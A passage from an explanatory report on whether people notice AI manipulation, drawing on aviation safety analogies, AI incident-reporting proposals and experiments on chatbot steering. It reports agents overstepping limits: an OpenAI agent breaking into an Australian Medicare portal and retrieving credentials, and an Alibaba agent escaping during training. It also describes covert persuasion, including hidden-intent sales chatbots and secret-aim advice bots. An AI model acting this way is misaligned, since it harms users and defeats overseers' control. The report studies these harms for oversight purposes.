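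Observers also miss things that pilots can report. Someone on the jump seat can see that the captain dialed in the wrong altitude, but not that the captain had slept badly or was thinking of a similar clearance from the day before. Observers, however, "may detect threats and errors that the crews themselves do not detect", according to the FAA. The guidance recommends using the sources together. If pilots report trouble with departures from one airport, for example, the airline can send more observers there to learn how large the problem is.

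This works only if somebody files that first report or the sample of flights includes the problem. An airline typically runs an audit every three years, and the FAA advises at least 50 observations for each type of aircraft. A hazard that affects one flight in 10,000 would probably be missing from that sample, however good the observers were. Pilots' reports cover every flight, so they are more likely to include rare hazards that somebody can notice.

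### Why a tilted aircraft can feel level

Some errors are hard to notice because everything feels normal. The best-studied example in aviation is spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of the aircraft's position or attitude (the way it is pointing and tilting). Of these cases, it is the most like successful manipulation, because the pilot is confident in a mistaken picture of what is happening.

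On the ground, people sense which way is down from the force of the floor pushing up on them. In the air, the wings supply that force, and it acts at right angles to the wings. When the plane banks, the force tilts with it. A passenger in a smooth turn still feels pressed straight down into the seat, and a drink on the tray table stays level with the tray. With the blinds down, the passenger may have no way to tell that the plane is leaning.

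Suppose a distracted pilot lets a plane roll slowly while the wings go on producing lift equal to its weight, *W*. At a bank angle of *φ*, the part of the lift that holds the plane up is:

vertical lift = *W* × cos *φ*

At a 10-degree bank, the upward part of the lift is still 98% of the plane's weight. At 30 degrees it is 87%, and the plane is losing height, but the force on the pilot's body has not changed and still runs straight down through the seat. If the bank steepens, the nose drops and the plane enters a graveyard spiral, which can feel like level flight for much of the way down.

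*Orientation and disorientation in aviation* (Stott, 2013) explains why pilots often don't feel the roll itself. In the laboratory, people do not sense a brief rotation until it reaches about 2.5 degrees per second, and the threshold is probably much higher in flight, especially for a busy pilot. A plane rolling at 2 degrees per second would reach a 30-degree bank in 15 seconds. Stott also points out that the inner ear is not at fault for the false sense of level, because an accelerometer in the cockpit would give the same reading. The pilot could correct the error only by looking at the horizon or the artificial horizon on the instrument panel.

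Two helicopter accidents show how wrong a crew's impression can be. One crew was approaching a North Sea oil platform on a dark, foggy night and could see almost nothing but the platform's lights. The pilots thought they were high above the platform and about to overshoot it, but the nose had gradually risen to 22 degrees and the helicopter was sinking. It hit the sea about 300 meters short of the platform, and everybody survived. The flight recorder showed that the direction of the force on the crew had barely changed as the nose rose, so they would have had no sense of tilting backward.

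In the other accident, a helicopter near a gas platform in Morecambe Bay, off northwest England, rolled to 38 degrees with its nose 38 degrees down. Experienced helicopter pilots thought this would have felt very alarming. Calculations from the flight recorder showed that it would have felt level and that the platform's lights would have stayed in the same place on the windscreen. These pilots were wrong about what the crew would have noticed, even with their training and all the time they wanted.

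### What accidents show and what pilots report

Stott cites a survey of British military accidents from 1983 to 2002. In 85% of those that involved disorientation, the pilot had not recognized it by the time the accident became inevitable. Civil accidents look similar. *The Magnitude of the Spatial Disorientation Problem in Transport Airplanes* (Newman and Rupert, 2020) reviewed reports on 94 accidents and incidents over 35 years and judged that the pilot flying was unaware of the disorientation in 64 and aware of it in 15. The other 15 reports did not contain enough information to judge. The unaware share is therefore between 68% and 84%, depending on how many of those 15 pilots were unaware.

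These are judgments about a pilot's awareness, which investigators often had to infer from the weather, the maneuver and the recorder data because 71 of the 94 events were fatal. Stott acknowledges that such conclusions are open to bias.

The percentages also cover only episodes of disorientation that ended in an accident. A pilot who recognizes the disorientation can look at the instruments and recover, so the episodes that end in a crash will mostly be the unrecognized ones. If pilots failed to recognize only a third of all episodes, but those were 11 times as likely to end in an accident, unrecognized disorientation would still account for 85% of accidents. The 85% is therefore little guide to how often pilots fail to recognize disorientation, though it does indicate that recognizing it matters a great deal.

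Pilots' reports depend heavily on the question they are asked. Surveys have usually given them a list of known illusions and asked which they had experienced. In one such survey, pilots who had received in-flight training in disorientation reported more episodes than those who had not. Stott suspects that the training made them better at spotting illusions rather than more disoriented. A common illusion is "the leans", in which a pilot flying level in cloud feels that one wing is low. It is distracting but seldom dangerous, because the pilot knows that the feeling and the instruments disagree. The sense of being level in a banked turn probably causes far more serious episodes, but it is so ordinary that the lists rarely include it.

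An unpublished survey of 100 pilots asked instead for their most recent experience of disorientation. Five described incidents that had put the flight at risk, and four of those five could not say what illusion had been involved. In a later survey, military pilots described in their own words any occasion when they had been confused about the aircraft's attitude or position, or had suddenly found that it was not what they expected. The word "illusion" appeared in only one of more than 300 reports. In 75% of the incidents they rated significant or severe, the pilots had not recognized the disorientation as it developed.

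That last result counts against a simple version of the argument about manipulation, because hundreds of pilots reported events, many of which they had missed at first. They could report them because something, such as a glance at the instruments or a break in the cloud, had corrected them in time. A better question also helped, since it asked about surprises and did not require pilots to name a cause. But the survey could not capture events that pilots never discovered, such as drifting into a bank and out again without looking at the instruments.

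### How much carries over to manipulation

The hazards in these cases do not adapt to the people watching for them. A slow roll does not get slower when pilots learn to check the horizon, and a catheter infection does not start to resemble the patient's original illness when nurses begin reporting infections. A shopping assistant trained to avoid complaints, however, might manipulate users in ways that become harder to notice as they learn what to look for. If trained crews and hospital staff miss this much when the hazards do not adapt, ordinary users may well miss more.

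However, pilots in cloud are busy, have seconds to act, and feel forces that would make an instrument give a false reading, whereas the shopper could have closed the chat and checked the stock page at her leisure. The percentages for disorientation and cockpit errors are therefore poor estimates of how often people miss manipulation. The hospital figures are no better, because the person expected to report is usually a staff member rather than the person harmed.

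The outside observers also had a medical chart, an airline's manual or a flight recorder to check against, yet they sometimes disagreed with one another. Anyone who reads AI transcripts for manipulation will need a comparable standard, and it may be harder to agree on what counts as undue pressure in a sales chat than on whether a crew skipped a checklist item. Manipulation is also less likely to come to light later. A banked plane eventually leaves the cloud or loses enough height for someone to notice, but a dishwasher sold under false pretenses still washes dishes well, so using it doesn't alert the buyer to the deception.

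The hospital evidence gives some support to repairing reporting rather than replacing it. Staff had noticed most of the events that reporting missed in 2025 but did not judge them reportable. Clearer definitions may have contributed to the rise in capture since 2012, although definitions still varied so much that HHS OIG asked federal agencies to align them and create a common classification of harm. A published list of manipulative tactics might similarly improve reporting for AI. It would help a customer who had caught the assistant inventing a shortage but dismissed it as normal sales talk. But a customer who believed in the shortage could read "false claims of limited stock" on the same list and reasonably conclude that it did not apply to her.

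## What AI incident databases and reporting rules can pick up

In existing and proposed AI reporting schemes, a journalist, an engineer or a government agency could file the report instead of the shopper, and any of them might know about the forty dishwashers. But one of them has to notice the event first, and who could notice it depends on the scheme.

### The case for copying aviation

Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued for near-miss reporting in AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023. The public learns about harmful AI mainly from the media, and people who catalog incidents rely on the same stories. Relying on these stories does nothing to prevent the next incident. A near miss shows how somebody stopped a serious incident in time. Shrishak proposed giving AI developers, designers and deployers an incentive to share near misses,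 using aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting scheme as a guide.

He lists manipulation among the harms that the media already report, but in his scheme company employees would do the reporting. An engineer who has seen the assistant inventing shortages could report it even if the shopper doesn't know, but one who looks only at sales figures will think the product is working.

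In *Message Incoming*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organization, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) set out a fuller plan. They want Congress to create a voluntary reporting hub, probably at the standards agency NIST, which, like NASA, doesn't punish the companies that would report to it. Companies, researchers and members of the public could all report. The form would require as little information as possible, reporters could reveal their names only to the hub's staff, and those who shared their reports could see more of everyone else's. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year. Croxton and colleagues think the existing databases, which draw mostly on the press, hold a small fraction of all incidents. That is probably right, but these measures would make people more willing to report incidents they already know about, not help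 them notice manipulation.

In August 2026 members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organizations, published the newest proposal, a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), organizations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would warn anyone affected and look for safeguards that keep failing. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. He points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that nobody publishes cases where an agent (an AI system that acts on its own) probes a boundary and fails.

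A failed sales pitch sets off no alarm, whereas an agent that tries to get past a security control may set one off. Justin Philip Flores, the reader who commented on Accascina's essay at CircleID, gives the example of an Alibaba agent that escaped during training. A cloud firewall caught it, but the team took the alert for an ordinary security incident and traced it to their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records. SAFE might also publish detection rules, which could help its members find events they would otherwise have missed, but somebody would have to recognize the first case before anyone could write the rule. And since SAFE deals with security, the dishwasher sale would probably fall outside its scope.

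The US railroad regulator copied aviation's scheme for reporting close calls, with NASA again handling the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined.

### Seven design choices, none of them detection

The railroad figure comes from Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, dams and pesticides, and identified seven choices that designers of a reporting system for AI would face.

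| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding somebody accountable |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | A hazard, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss, or harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law |
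| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens afterward | Sharing the information, disclosing it, an audit, or action by a regulator |

The list does not include detection. Wei and Heim exclude technical methods for detecting incidents from their scope, which is reasonable for a paper about institutions. They also mention psychological manipulation as a harm that traditional safety science did not anticipate.

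Two of the seven choices still affect who notices an event, and one of them is who may report. Collisions between wildlife and airliners are an encouraging case, because one study estimated that 91% of them are reported to the FAA. Most of those reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. A bird strike tends to leave a dent or a dead bird, which a pilot, a mechanic or an airport worker can find. In a private chat with a shopping assistant, the shopper is the only witness, and giving her more ways to report will not help her notice what happened. If she does find out, she will probably complain to the store. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and 10% told a government agency.

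Another question is whether to accept reports of hazards. Wei and Heim note that some hazards may be visible only to experts and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), who may need their own reporting channel. An expert who discovered that the assistant's training rewarded expensive sales could report that flaw without finding a misled customer. Of everything in these proposals, hazard reporting comes closest to covering manipulation that its targets don't notice, but it still depends on an expert having access to the assistant and a reason to examine it.

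### How a case enters the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection of such cases. Anyone can submit one, and editors decide what to publish. A new incident needs an outside report, usually in the news. The editors make an exception for "variants", which share the causes, harms and AI system of an incident already on file. So the shopper could add her dishwasher case only after an outside report had exposed the same assistant. A similar monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, collects its cases from news sites automatically.

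The database's editors acknowledge this limit in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), which describes the data as "bounded by what enters public view" and lagging behind events. The roundup covers more than 80 cases added in April and May 2025, and their titles give a rough idea of which kinds of manipulation become public.

Fraud is common among the reported cases but does not dominate them, although it should if people mostly discover manipulation after losing money. Of the 77 cases numbered 1008 to 1084, 20 have titles that mention scams, fraud, phishing or its telephone equivalent. The share rises to about a third if we add titles that describe a fraud in other words, such as one about scammers who cloned a daughter's voice to get $2,000 from her mother in Colorado. Many of the rest are political deepfakes, fake medical endorsements and sexual images, and others don't involve deceiving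 anyone. Not every fraud on the list has a known victim who paid. Several are fake videos of politicians promoting investments, which a reporter or the politician's office could recognize as false without hearing from anyone who had lost money.

In most of these deceptions, a fact that outsiders could check eventually contradicted the story. The daughter was safe at home, for example, or the president had not withdrawn from the election. Only one of the 77 titles describes a covert attempt to change people's opinions in conversation, and none describes an assistant that quietly steered a customer's purchase or a manager's approval. Such cases may have been rare in 2025, but the list would look the same if they were common and nobody noticed. Two months of titles from one database are also a small sample.

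### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The one exception is *Incident 1043* in the AI Incident Database. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers from the University of Zurich posted roughly 1,783 AI-written comments there over about four months in late 2024 and early 2025, without telling anyone. Some of the accounts posed as people with a personal stake in the argument, including sexual assault survivors and members of racial minorities, and the researchers reportedly profiled users to tailor the replies. The forum's moderators made this public on April 26, 2025, and it entered the database because of the press coverage that followed.

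The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers. According to the moderators' announcement, the researchers had written to them the month before, after the experiment, because the study's ethics approval required disclosure. No complaint from a target appears to have played a part. In a draft of their results, the researchers wrote that users had never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

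The only report therefore came from the researchers who did the steering. An advertiser or a political campaign doing the same thing would have had no ethics board and no reason to write to the moderators. If the researchers had kept quiet, the database would presumably have no entry for any of the 1,783 comments.

The case is weaker evidence in other respects. As in the choice blindness experiments, silence on the forum does not prove that nobody was suspicious, and the researchers were not neutral judges of how well their own disguise worked. The targets also knew that somebody was trying to change their minds, because they had asked for it. But they did not know that the assault survivor was invented or that the reply drew on a profile of them, so a user who found the argument persuasive would have had no reason to complain.

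### What starts the clock in law

Databases depend on people volunteering information, but laws can require companies to report whether or not they want to. Since 2023, China has required generative AI providers to tell the government about illegal content and to give users a way to report problems, according to Wei and Heim. The table lists the main European and Californian rules as adopted.

| Rule | What companies have to report | What starts the deadline | Any duty to look |
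|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), for systems it classes as high-risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | The company becomes aware of the incident | Companies must monitor how their systems perform in use |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), for the most capable models; signing is voluntary | Serious incidents as the Act defines them | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | Companies assess the risk of harmful manipulation and check outside sources for incidents |
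| California's SB 53 (2025), for developers of frontier models | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered models; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises such a risk | The developer discovers the incident | Large developers must publish how they identify incidents |

All three deadlines start when the company knows, and the harms covered are large. Selling a dishwasher with a false claim about stock would not count under any of these rules, but an assistant talking a hospital manager into approving a dangerous order might. The last item in California's list is unusual because the deceived party is the developer, an operator in the sense used here. But the developer has to detect the deception before it can report it.

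Another article of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or deliberately manipulative ones, to distort behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. Yet the Act's incident reports depend on somebody noticing the result. The code of practice goes further, since a company can test a model for harmful manipulation before anyone uses it. Companies that sign the code also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make reporting easier for users. These sources are less helpful because, apart from some of the research papers, they mostly contain what a victim or bystander has already noticed.

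A reporting deadline that starts on discovery can discourage companies from looking for incidents. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records of incidents. They also describe a gap in some US states' data-breach laws, which exempted encrypted data. Companies used it to avoid reporting breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A company that never reviews its sales chats would not even need such a gap, because it would know of no incidents to report. A deadline that started when the company should have known about an incident, as the FAA's can for pilots, would remove some of the incentive not to look.

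### Twelve weeks in the Medicare portal

An Australian case from 2026 shows how much delay a legal duty to report can remove. On June 18 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had given an experimental model a research question about spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into the non-public part of the service, ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. The company told the agency that runs the site on September 10, 12 weeks after the break-in, in an email to a public mailbox, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

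OpenAI took twelve weeks to disclose the intrusion, which Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained was "way too long", but for about the first eight weeks the company did not know about it. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August. Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it was reviewing earlier training and testing to see who else they had affected. OpenAI then took about four more weeks to disclose the intrusion, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

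A reporting duty can shorten those four weeks. OpenAI has so far had no such duty in Australia. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that the decision to notify was up to them, and said they would welcome a law. In November the government announced that it would require companies to report cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour", meaning conduct that the developer did not intend. According to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties. The FAA offers pilots much the same arrangement. The bill is due in parliament in 2027.

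The eight weeks need a different remedy, which two other parts of the Australian plan might supply. A new regulator would be able to have models tested independently, so the government would not have to wait for a company to discover a problem. Officials are also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm, which would apply to companies that had not taken reasonable steps and would make ignorance a poor defense. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

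OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion without a report from the target. It had records of what its models had done, a reason to reread them and a fairly clear test, which was whether the agent had permission to be in those files. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the intrusion and called in staff to review it urgently. The store selling dishwashers also has records of its sales chats. But "only two left" looks the same in a chat log whether the warehouse holds two machines or forty, so whoever rereads the chats will also need the stock figures.

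## Experiments on whether people notice AI steering and whether warnings help

Researchers running an experiment decide which product or opinion a chatbot will promote, so they can measure how far it steered participants without relying on them to report it. They can then ask the participants whether they noticed.

Most participants in these experiments do not notice the steering, as the argument about reporting predicts. Some other results fit it less well. In the largest shopping experiment described here, hiding the steering made it weaker, and many people who knew about it went along with it anyway.

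### A free book and a helpful chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Software picked a random fifth of the titles it showed them and marked those as sponsored. Because the selection was random, the sponsored titles were no better on average than the rest, and people choosing freely would have picked one about 20% of the time. Any excess over 20% measures influence without relying on people's stated reasons.

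Some participants used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models, which the researchers instructed differently for each group. In the first group, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the second, it tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, and in the third, it also hid its intent. The fourth group talked to a persuading chatbot too, but the researchers warned them that it would promote some products and labeled those products "Sponsored".

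Afterward, a survey asked whether people had perceived any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which products the system had favored.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |
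| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |

Detection accuracy is a score for each participant, averaged over the group. Someone who named four books as promoted, three of them sponsored, would score 75%, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of people reported bias and their average score was 80.1%, which gives a group average of 17.9%. The group average is low mainly because most people reported no bias. Those who did could usually identify the books the chatbot had promoted.

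This is encouraging for a reporting system. A store with thousands of customers would have hundreds who could point an investigator to the right products if asked. But these participants were answering a direct question about bias minutes after making their choice, and presumably fewer people would come forward on their own.

People also report bias when there is little to find. More than a tenth of the search users reported it, although the search engine had hardly affected their choices. Only 24.4% of the books they named were sponsored, close to what guessing would produce. When the chatbot hid its intent, the share of users reporting bias was not statistically different from the share among search users. If a store's assistant used hidden persuasion on 100 customers and treated another 900 neutrally, then at the rates in the table, about 15 of the 100 and about 96 of the 900 would report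 bias.

The tactics would be hard to describe on a reporting form. The persuading chatbot praised sponsored books lavishly but seldom lied about them. The tactics most closely linked to a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and flat, uninformative descriptions of them. That link may partly reflect differences between the conversations, since the models chose their tactics in response to each person. A shopping assistant could likewise steer a shopper without inventing a shortage, by describing the expensive dishwasher at length and remarking that the cheaper one is fairly basic. The shopper could check every sentence and find no lies.

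### Hiding the pitch made it weaker

When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. Chance alone would produce 20%, so the chatbot's influence fell by about half, from 41 percentage points to 21. Detection accuracy also fell by about half.

The models seem to have hidden their promotion of the sponsored books largely by promoting them less. They wrote about all the books more evenly and less often tailored their praise of the sponsored ones to the reader's tastes. Salvi and colleagues estimate that such changes in tactics account for 57% of the drop in influence.

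By a rough calculation, the ordinary persuading chatbot probably left more people steered and unaware than the chatbot that hid its intent, because it steered so many more. Of every 100 people who talked to the ordinary persuading chatbot, about 41 chose a sponsored book because of it, and 22 reported bias. Even if all 22 were among the 41, another 19 were steered without reporting anything. If steered people noticed about as often as everyone else, the number was 32. For the chatbot that hid its intent, the same calculation gives at least 6 people, and 18 if steered people noticed as often as the rest.

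In this experiment, therefore, the most effective manipulation was not the least visible, although most people still did not report steering that worked.

The result also complicates the earlier worry that penalizing complaints would push an assistant toward tactics that nobody notices, since those tactics might also lead to fewer sales. The evidence for this is thin.

A single instruction is a much weaker pressure than training on millions of sales, which might produce tactics that are both hidden and effective. When the five models hid their intent, the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 28.7% to 50.6%, depending on the model. With only about 80 people per model, those differences could be due to chance.

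### What people did once they knew

Before explaining the experiment, the researchers offered participants a choice between their book and a dollar. About a third kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Participants also rated the session 4.16 out of 5 on average, whether the chatbot had persuaded them or described the books neutrally, so a store that relied on satisfaction surveys would have seen no sign of a problem.

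The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again between the book and the dollar. In the three groups with a persuading chatbot, 73 of the roughly 460 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, or about one in six. Eleven people switched from the dollar to the book. In the search group, about one in 13 gave up the book.

Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people. The figures may understate the reaction, since they include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and had less reason to change their minds. Still, most people stood by their choice even after the researchers told them exactly what had happened and which products were involved, which is more than most targets ever learn. A shopper who finds out about the steering but still likes what she bought may well decide she has nothing to report.

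### Advice from a chatbot with a secret aim

Choosing the wrong free book does little harm, but *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied advice on more personal matters, with 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Some chatbots had a secret aim that would harm the user, such as encouraging high-risk investments. Others had one that would help the user, or none at all.

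Chatbots with a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved toward the harmful belief. But across all participants, including those whose chatbot was neutral, ratings moved by almost 16 points on average, counting changes in either direction. It is normal to change one's mind after a conversation, so participants could not tell from the change alone that anyone had planned it.

Shen and colleagues asked participants how manipulative the chatbot had seemed, but they analyzed only changes in belief, so their results are evidence of influence and not of whether people noticed it. They also cite an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives moved people toward harmful financial and emotional choices. Chatbots given only a hidden objective were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological strategies. If that holds generally,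 a list of forbidden tactics would not prevent much of the harm, because a model with the wrong objective can cause it without being told which tactics to use.

Recognizable tactics also poorly predicted how much a conversation changed someone's mind. Shen and colleagues applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to all the conversations. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the change, at just 0.14. A warning system built on these methods might therefore interrupt harmless conversations and miss influential ones.

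### Labels and lessons

In the book experiment, the "Sponsored" labels and the warning helped some people notice the steering, raising the share who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%. But 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. The margin of error is wide enough that the labels could have reduced sponsored choices by 15 percentage points or increased them by 4.

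Surprisingly, six in ten people reported no bias even after reading a warning and seeing the labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the labels but did not connect them to the way the chatbot argued. Participants may also have thought that openly disclosed promotion did not count as bias. If so, the survey question undercounted people who noticed the promotion, perhaps in the other groups too, much as the first choice blindness experiments undercounted people who noticed a swap but kept quiet.

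Choosing a labeled book isn't necessarily a mistake, either. The book matched the reader's request, and a reader can want a book while knowing that somebody paid to promote it. But the labels did not show that the chatbot was also playing down the alternatives.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment, a 2024 study by Tobias Werner and colleagues, in which some people correctly identified that an assistant was steering their purchases but still often chose the option it promoted. This weakens the claim that manipulation usually fails once its target notices it, at least when the manipulation does not rely on a lie. A shopper who learns that the assistant favors the expensive model may still think that model sounds better.

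Training people in advance has had mixed results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that lessons about misinformation tactics made people better at judging content without making them distrust everything. In five other studies, lessons about emotional manipulation helped people identify it but did not help them tell true claims from false ones unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of this research used fixed material such as social media posts, whereas in a conversation manipulative messages are mixed with useful ones and the user has to keep making decisions.

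### A watchdog that barks

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested both lessons and live warnings. They had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages contained a scripted dark pattern, a tactic that steers users against their own interests. The chatbot might flatter the user, claim to have human memories, slip in a topic the user hadn't asked about, give harmful advice or favor a brand. After each of these messages, the participant had to make a decision, such as whether to accept a suggestion. Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

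The researchers divided people into five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two groups read about the five tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The other two groups saw an animated dog beside the chat. When separate software detected a tactic, the dog barked, named the tactic and asked a question about the message. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to write an answer before continuing.

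| Help | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Lesson | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Lesson and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warning | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warning with compulsory answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four fifths of all participants never flagged a manipulative message, and no kind of help significantly changed that. Only the live warning that people could dismiss significantly reduced how often they followed the chatbot. In the clearest example, the chatbot favored the lower-rated and more expensive of two real hotels. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the warning.

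People who got this warning did not report noticing more manipulation in a survey afterward. Someone who has just seen a dog bark at a message has little reason to flag it as well, which is a simpler explanation for the flags than unconscious resistance.

In the group that could dismiss the warnings, each person received about 13 on average, including about four for messages with no scripted tactic. Human reviewers found manipulation in only 2% of a sample of such messages, so most of those four were probably false alarms. The warnings may have made people more discerning or just more inclined to refuse. The reported compliance rate cannot show which, because it covers only the steered decisions.

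The 71.7% figure also doesn't measure the chatbot's influence, since people would have accepted some of the suggestions from an honest chatbot. With 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed modest benefits from the lessons. But the warning's effect remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Labels that name the tactic

The strongest result for live warnings comes from Smith and colleagues' experiment with live labels. 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money, and it secretly pushed them toward a harmful view. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and explained the tactic and the hidden motive behind it.

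People without labels moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's view on a 100-point scale, while people with labels moved 3.3 points. Average trust in the chatbot's intentions was 3.5 out of 7 with labels and 5.0 without them, so people without labels generally thought the chatbot meant well while it was misleading them.

These labels may have worked better than the "Sponsored" labels because they explained what a sentence was doing to the reader. The chatbot's aim probably mattered too. People who learn that a financial adviser wants them to take dangerous risks have good reason to ignore the advice, but a publisher's payment to promote a novel is only a weak reason to choose another one. The experiments also measured different things, and it is easier for people to move a slider to show they haven't been fooled than to give up a book they want.

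The labels came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it recorded the tactic it was about to use. A commercial product would not have that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, their software agreed with human reviewers only slightly more often than chance. The experiment therefore shows what nearly perfect warnings could do, so the barking dog is a better guide to what today's imperfect warnings do.

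People seldom confronted the chatbot, even with the labels in front of them. Only 4.6% of their messages challenged its motives, for example by asking whether it was trying to manipulate them. Another 28.4% disputed what it had said, and 40.5% offered no resistance. Many of these people were probably not persuaded, since their beliefs moved so little, but someone reading only their messages might not have known that.

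### A good warning can produce no reports

The formula for reporting includes noticing, judging and filing, but not resisting. A person can notice steering and still follow it, as the shoppers in Werner's study did, or turn down a bad suggestion without identifying it as manipulation. In the AI Watchdog experiment, flagging messages and following the chatbot were also associated with different personal traits. People who were better at spotting misinformation flagged slightly more messages but followed the chatbot about as often as everyone else. People who trusted AI more followed it more often and reported less manipulation.

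Judging a remedy by counting reports can therefore mislead. The "Sponsored" labels nearly doubled the share of people who reported bias but had no significant effect on their choices. The barking dog did have a significant effect on choices, though the number of flags barely changed. A safety office that received only the reports and flags would prefer the labels, because it would not see that the dog had turned harmful events into what it calls near misses, which nobody reported.

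None of these experiments measured whether people would file a report with an outside body. The closest measure was whether participants clicked a flag beside a message, which takes much less effort than filling in a form. Participants who rarely flagged messages seem unlikely to report them to a regulator, though a person who has lost money might be more motivated.

### When the target is supposed to be the safeguard

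Unlike someone choosing a book, the purchasing manager, who approves the orders an AI assistant proposes, has the job of looking for mistakes and may have training and access to the supplier's records. These should help, but the manager may also see so many proposals that each gets only a few seconds.

Experiments on operators misled by AI are harder to find than experiments on consumers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite one in which 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases after an AI system gave them biased recommendations. The researchers tried three ways of making participants stop and think before accepting a recommendation, and none reduced the bias in their decisions. The experiment tested biased advice, which is not the same as manipulation, but it is relevant because a supervisor has to resist both.

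The barking dog experiment offers little support for making a manager write a reason for every approval. People who had to write an answer to each warning followed 63.0% of the steered suggestions. That share did not differ significantly from the shares for people who had no help and people who could dismiss the warning, but the groups were too small to rule out a benefit. The choice blindness studies also suggest caution, because people can write a fluent justification for a choice they never made.

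The presentation task was closer to ordinary office work. At the end, the chatbot suggested including internal discussions and clients' names. Participants flagged only 2% of the messages with harmful advice and followed 60% of them. These figures also cover messages that encouraged overeating on the Paris trip. The true share followed may be higher, because the researchers counted unanswered questions as refusals. But the company and clients were imaginary, so nobody risked a job by agreeing.

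### How far the results carry

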